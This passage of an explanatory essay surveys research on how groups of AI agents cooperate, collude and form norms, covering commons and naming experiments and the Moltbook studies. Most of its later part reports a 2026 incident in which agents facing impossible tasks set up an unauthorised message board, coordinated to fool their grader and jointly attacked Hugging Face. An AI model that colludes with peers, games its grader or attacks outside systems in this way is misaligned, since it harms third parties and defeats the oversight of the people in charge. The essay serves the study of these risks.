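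Two of the other cases involve separate owners. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading by many firms helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices, which recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. In Germany, petrol stations' profit margins rose after competing stations began to use pricing software. These programs were much simpler than today's AIs, but the cases show that independent ownership doesn't prevent collective accidents or something that looks like collusion.

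Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its own user isn't enough, because the faithful AIs of two users with opposed interests may still fight. They say they leave out nearly all the possible benefits of having many agents, such as robustness and help with cooperation, so their list of failures isn't enough to judge whether several AIs are safer overall.

In experiments, some language models cooperate much better than others. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had groups of five agents share a simulated lake. The lake could hold 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents left each month doubled, up to that limit. The group could catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, but each agent could gain in the short term by taking more than its 10-ton share. Most models soon emptied the lake, and even the best model sustained the fish stock in fewer than 54%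 of runs. Groups did better when the agents could talk to each other.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether generosity would spread over generations. Agents could give away some of their money, and the recipient got double the amount. After each generation of 12 agents, the richest half survived, and new agents could learn from their strategies. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and much richer, while societies of GPT-4o did not.

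Both experiments mainly tested groups made up of copies of one model, so the results show how well members of a lineage cooperate with each other, but not how Claude would treat GPT-4o if they shared a lake. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

A third experiment suggests that groups can have tendencies that their members don't. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents from groups of 24 to 200 and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, but whole groups still settled on a single name. Some groups strongly favoured certain names even though their members had no such preference when tested alone. A committed minority could make the whole group switch to a new name, although how large that minority had to be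 varied widely between models.

Each of these groups also ran on a single model. The finding about minorities is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping that a few aligned AIs could influence many others, but a few misaligned AIs could presumably do the same. An agent loses almost nothing by changing a name, whereas an AI might strongly resist attempts to change its aims.

### What happened on Moltbook?

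Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, offers a much larger test, though a poorly controlled one. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days of activity. They found very little that resembled a society:

- Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks.
- In 91.4% of cases, the author of a post never returned to the discussion below it.
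- Almost 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered, and open disagreement was extremely rare.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by measuring how posts changed over time. The average content of the network soon stabilized, but individual posts stayed varied. Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and no lasting leaders emerged.

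Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *MoltNet*. They followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. For example, an agent could copy a community's usual style of post without changing its views in response to another agent. Until someone applies both methods to the same agents, Moltbook is weak evidence about whether AI societies form norms.

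It is also unclear how many populations the agents formed. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* claims, without giving a source, that most of them were copies of Claude. If so, those copies belonged to one lineage, even though they ran on computers with many owners.

They also took instructions from one place. By default, each agent downloaded a list of tasks from Moltbook every 30 minutes and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to these instructions and found that the agents' behaviour often changed immediately. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the list. One redesign in March halved the number of posts per day. Whoever wrote the list could therefore steer over 100,000 agents at once, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of independent powers.

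The same study found that agents published passwords and discussed how to attack computer systems, and that the votes meant to filter out bad content had almost no effect. Having many agents doesn't guarantee that they will police each other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case so far happened inside OpenAI in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that other agents were running alongside them, and set up a message board without permission.

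More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. Together they tried to find a way to fool the program they thought would mark their work. Some began to attack Hugging Face, hoping to learn more about how the marking worked, and about 700 eventually joined the attack.

Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

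Their cooperation was also more elaborate than anything in the Moltbook studies. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and by 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the marking program.

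All of these agents came from one developer. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary under the same title, adds that most of them ran on a single internal model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. They also pursued much the same goal, a passing score. They were close to a single population in origin and aims. The case supports the prediction that similar AIs that behave badly would coordinate easily. It doesn't show that AIs from rival developers, with different aims, would do the same.

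It also suggests that a few well-behaved AIs may not be enough. At most about 50 of the 533 agents held back at first, and the attack went on without them. An AI that refuses to join an attack protects people only if it also warns them or stops the others, and a warning helps only if the humans in charge can act on it.

The investigation shows why independent checks are hard to arrange. Wijk and colleagues had so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no specific lies in its work but were not confident they would have caught any. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that future investigators probably will have one.

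A model from another company would have been a more independent investigator, as Naam recommends. But OpenAI would have had to show a competitor's AI more than a thousand confidential records of how its own unreleased model reasoned, and the two models might still have overlooked some of the same things.
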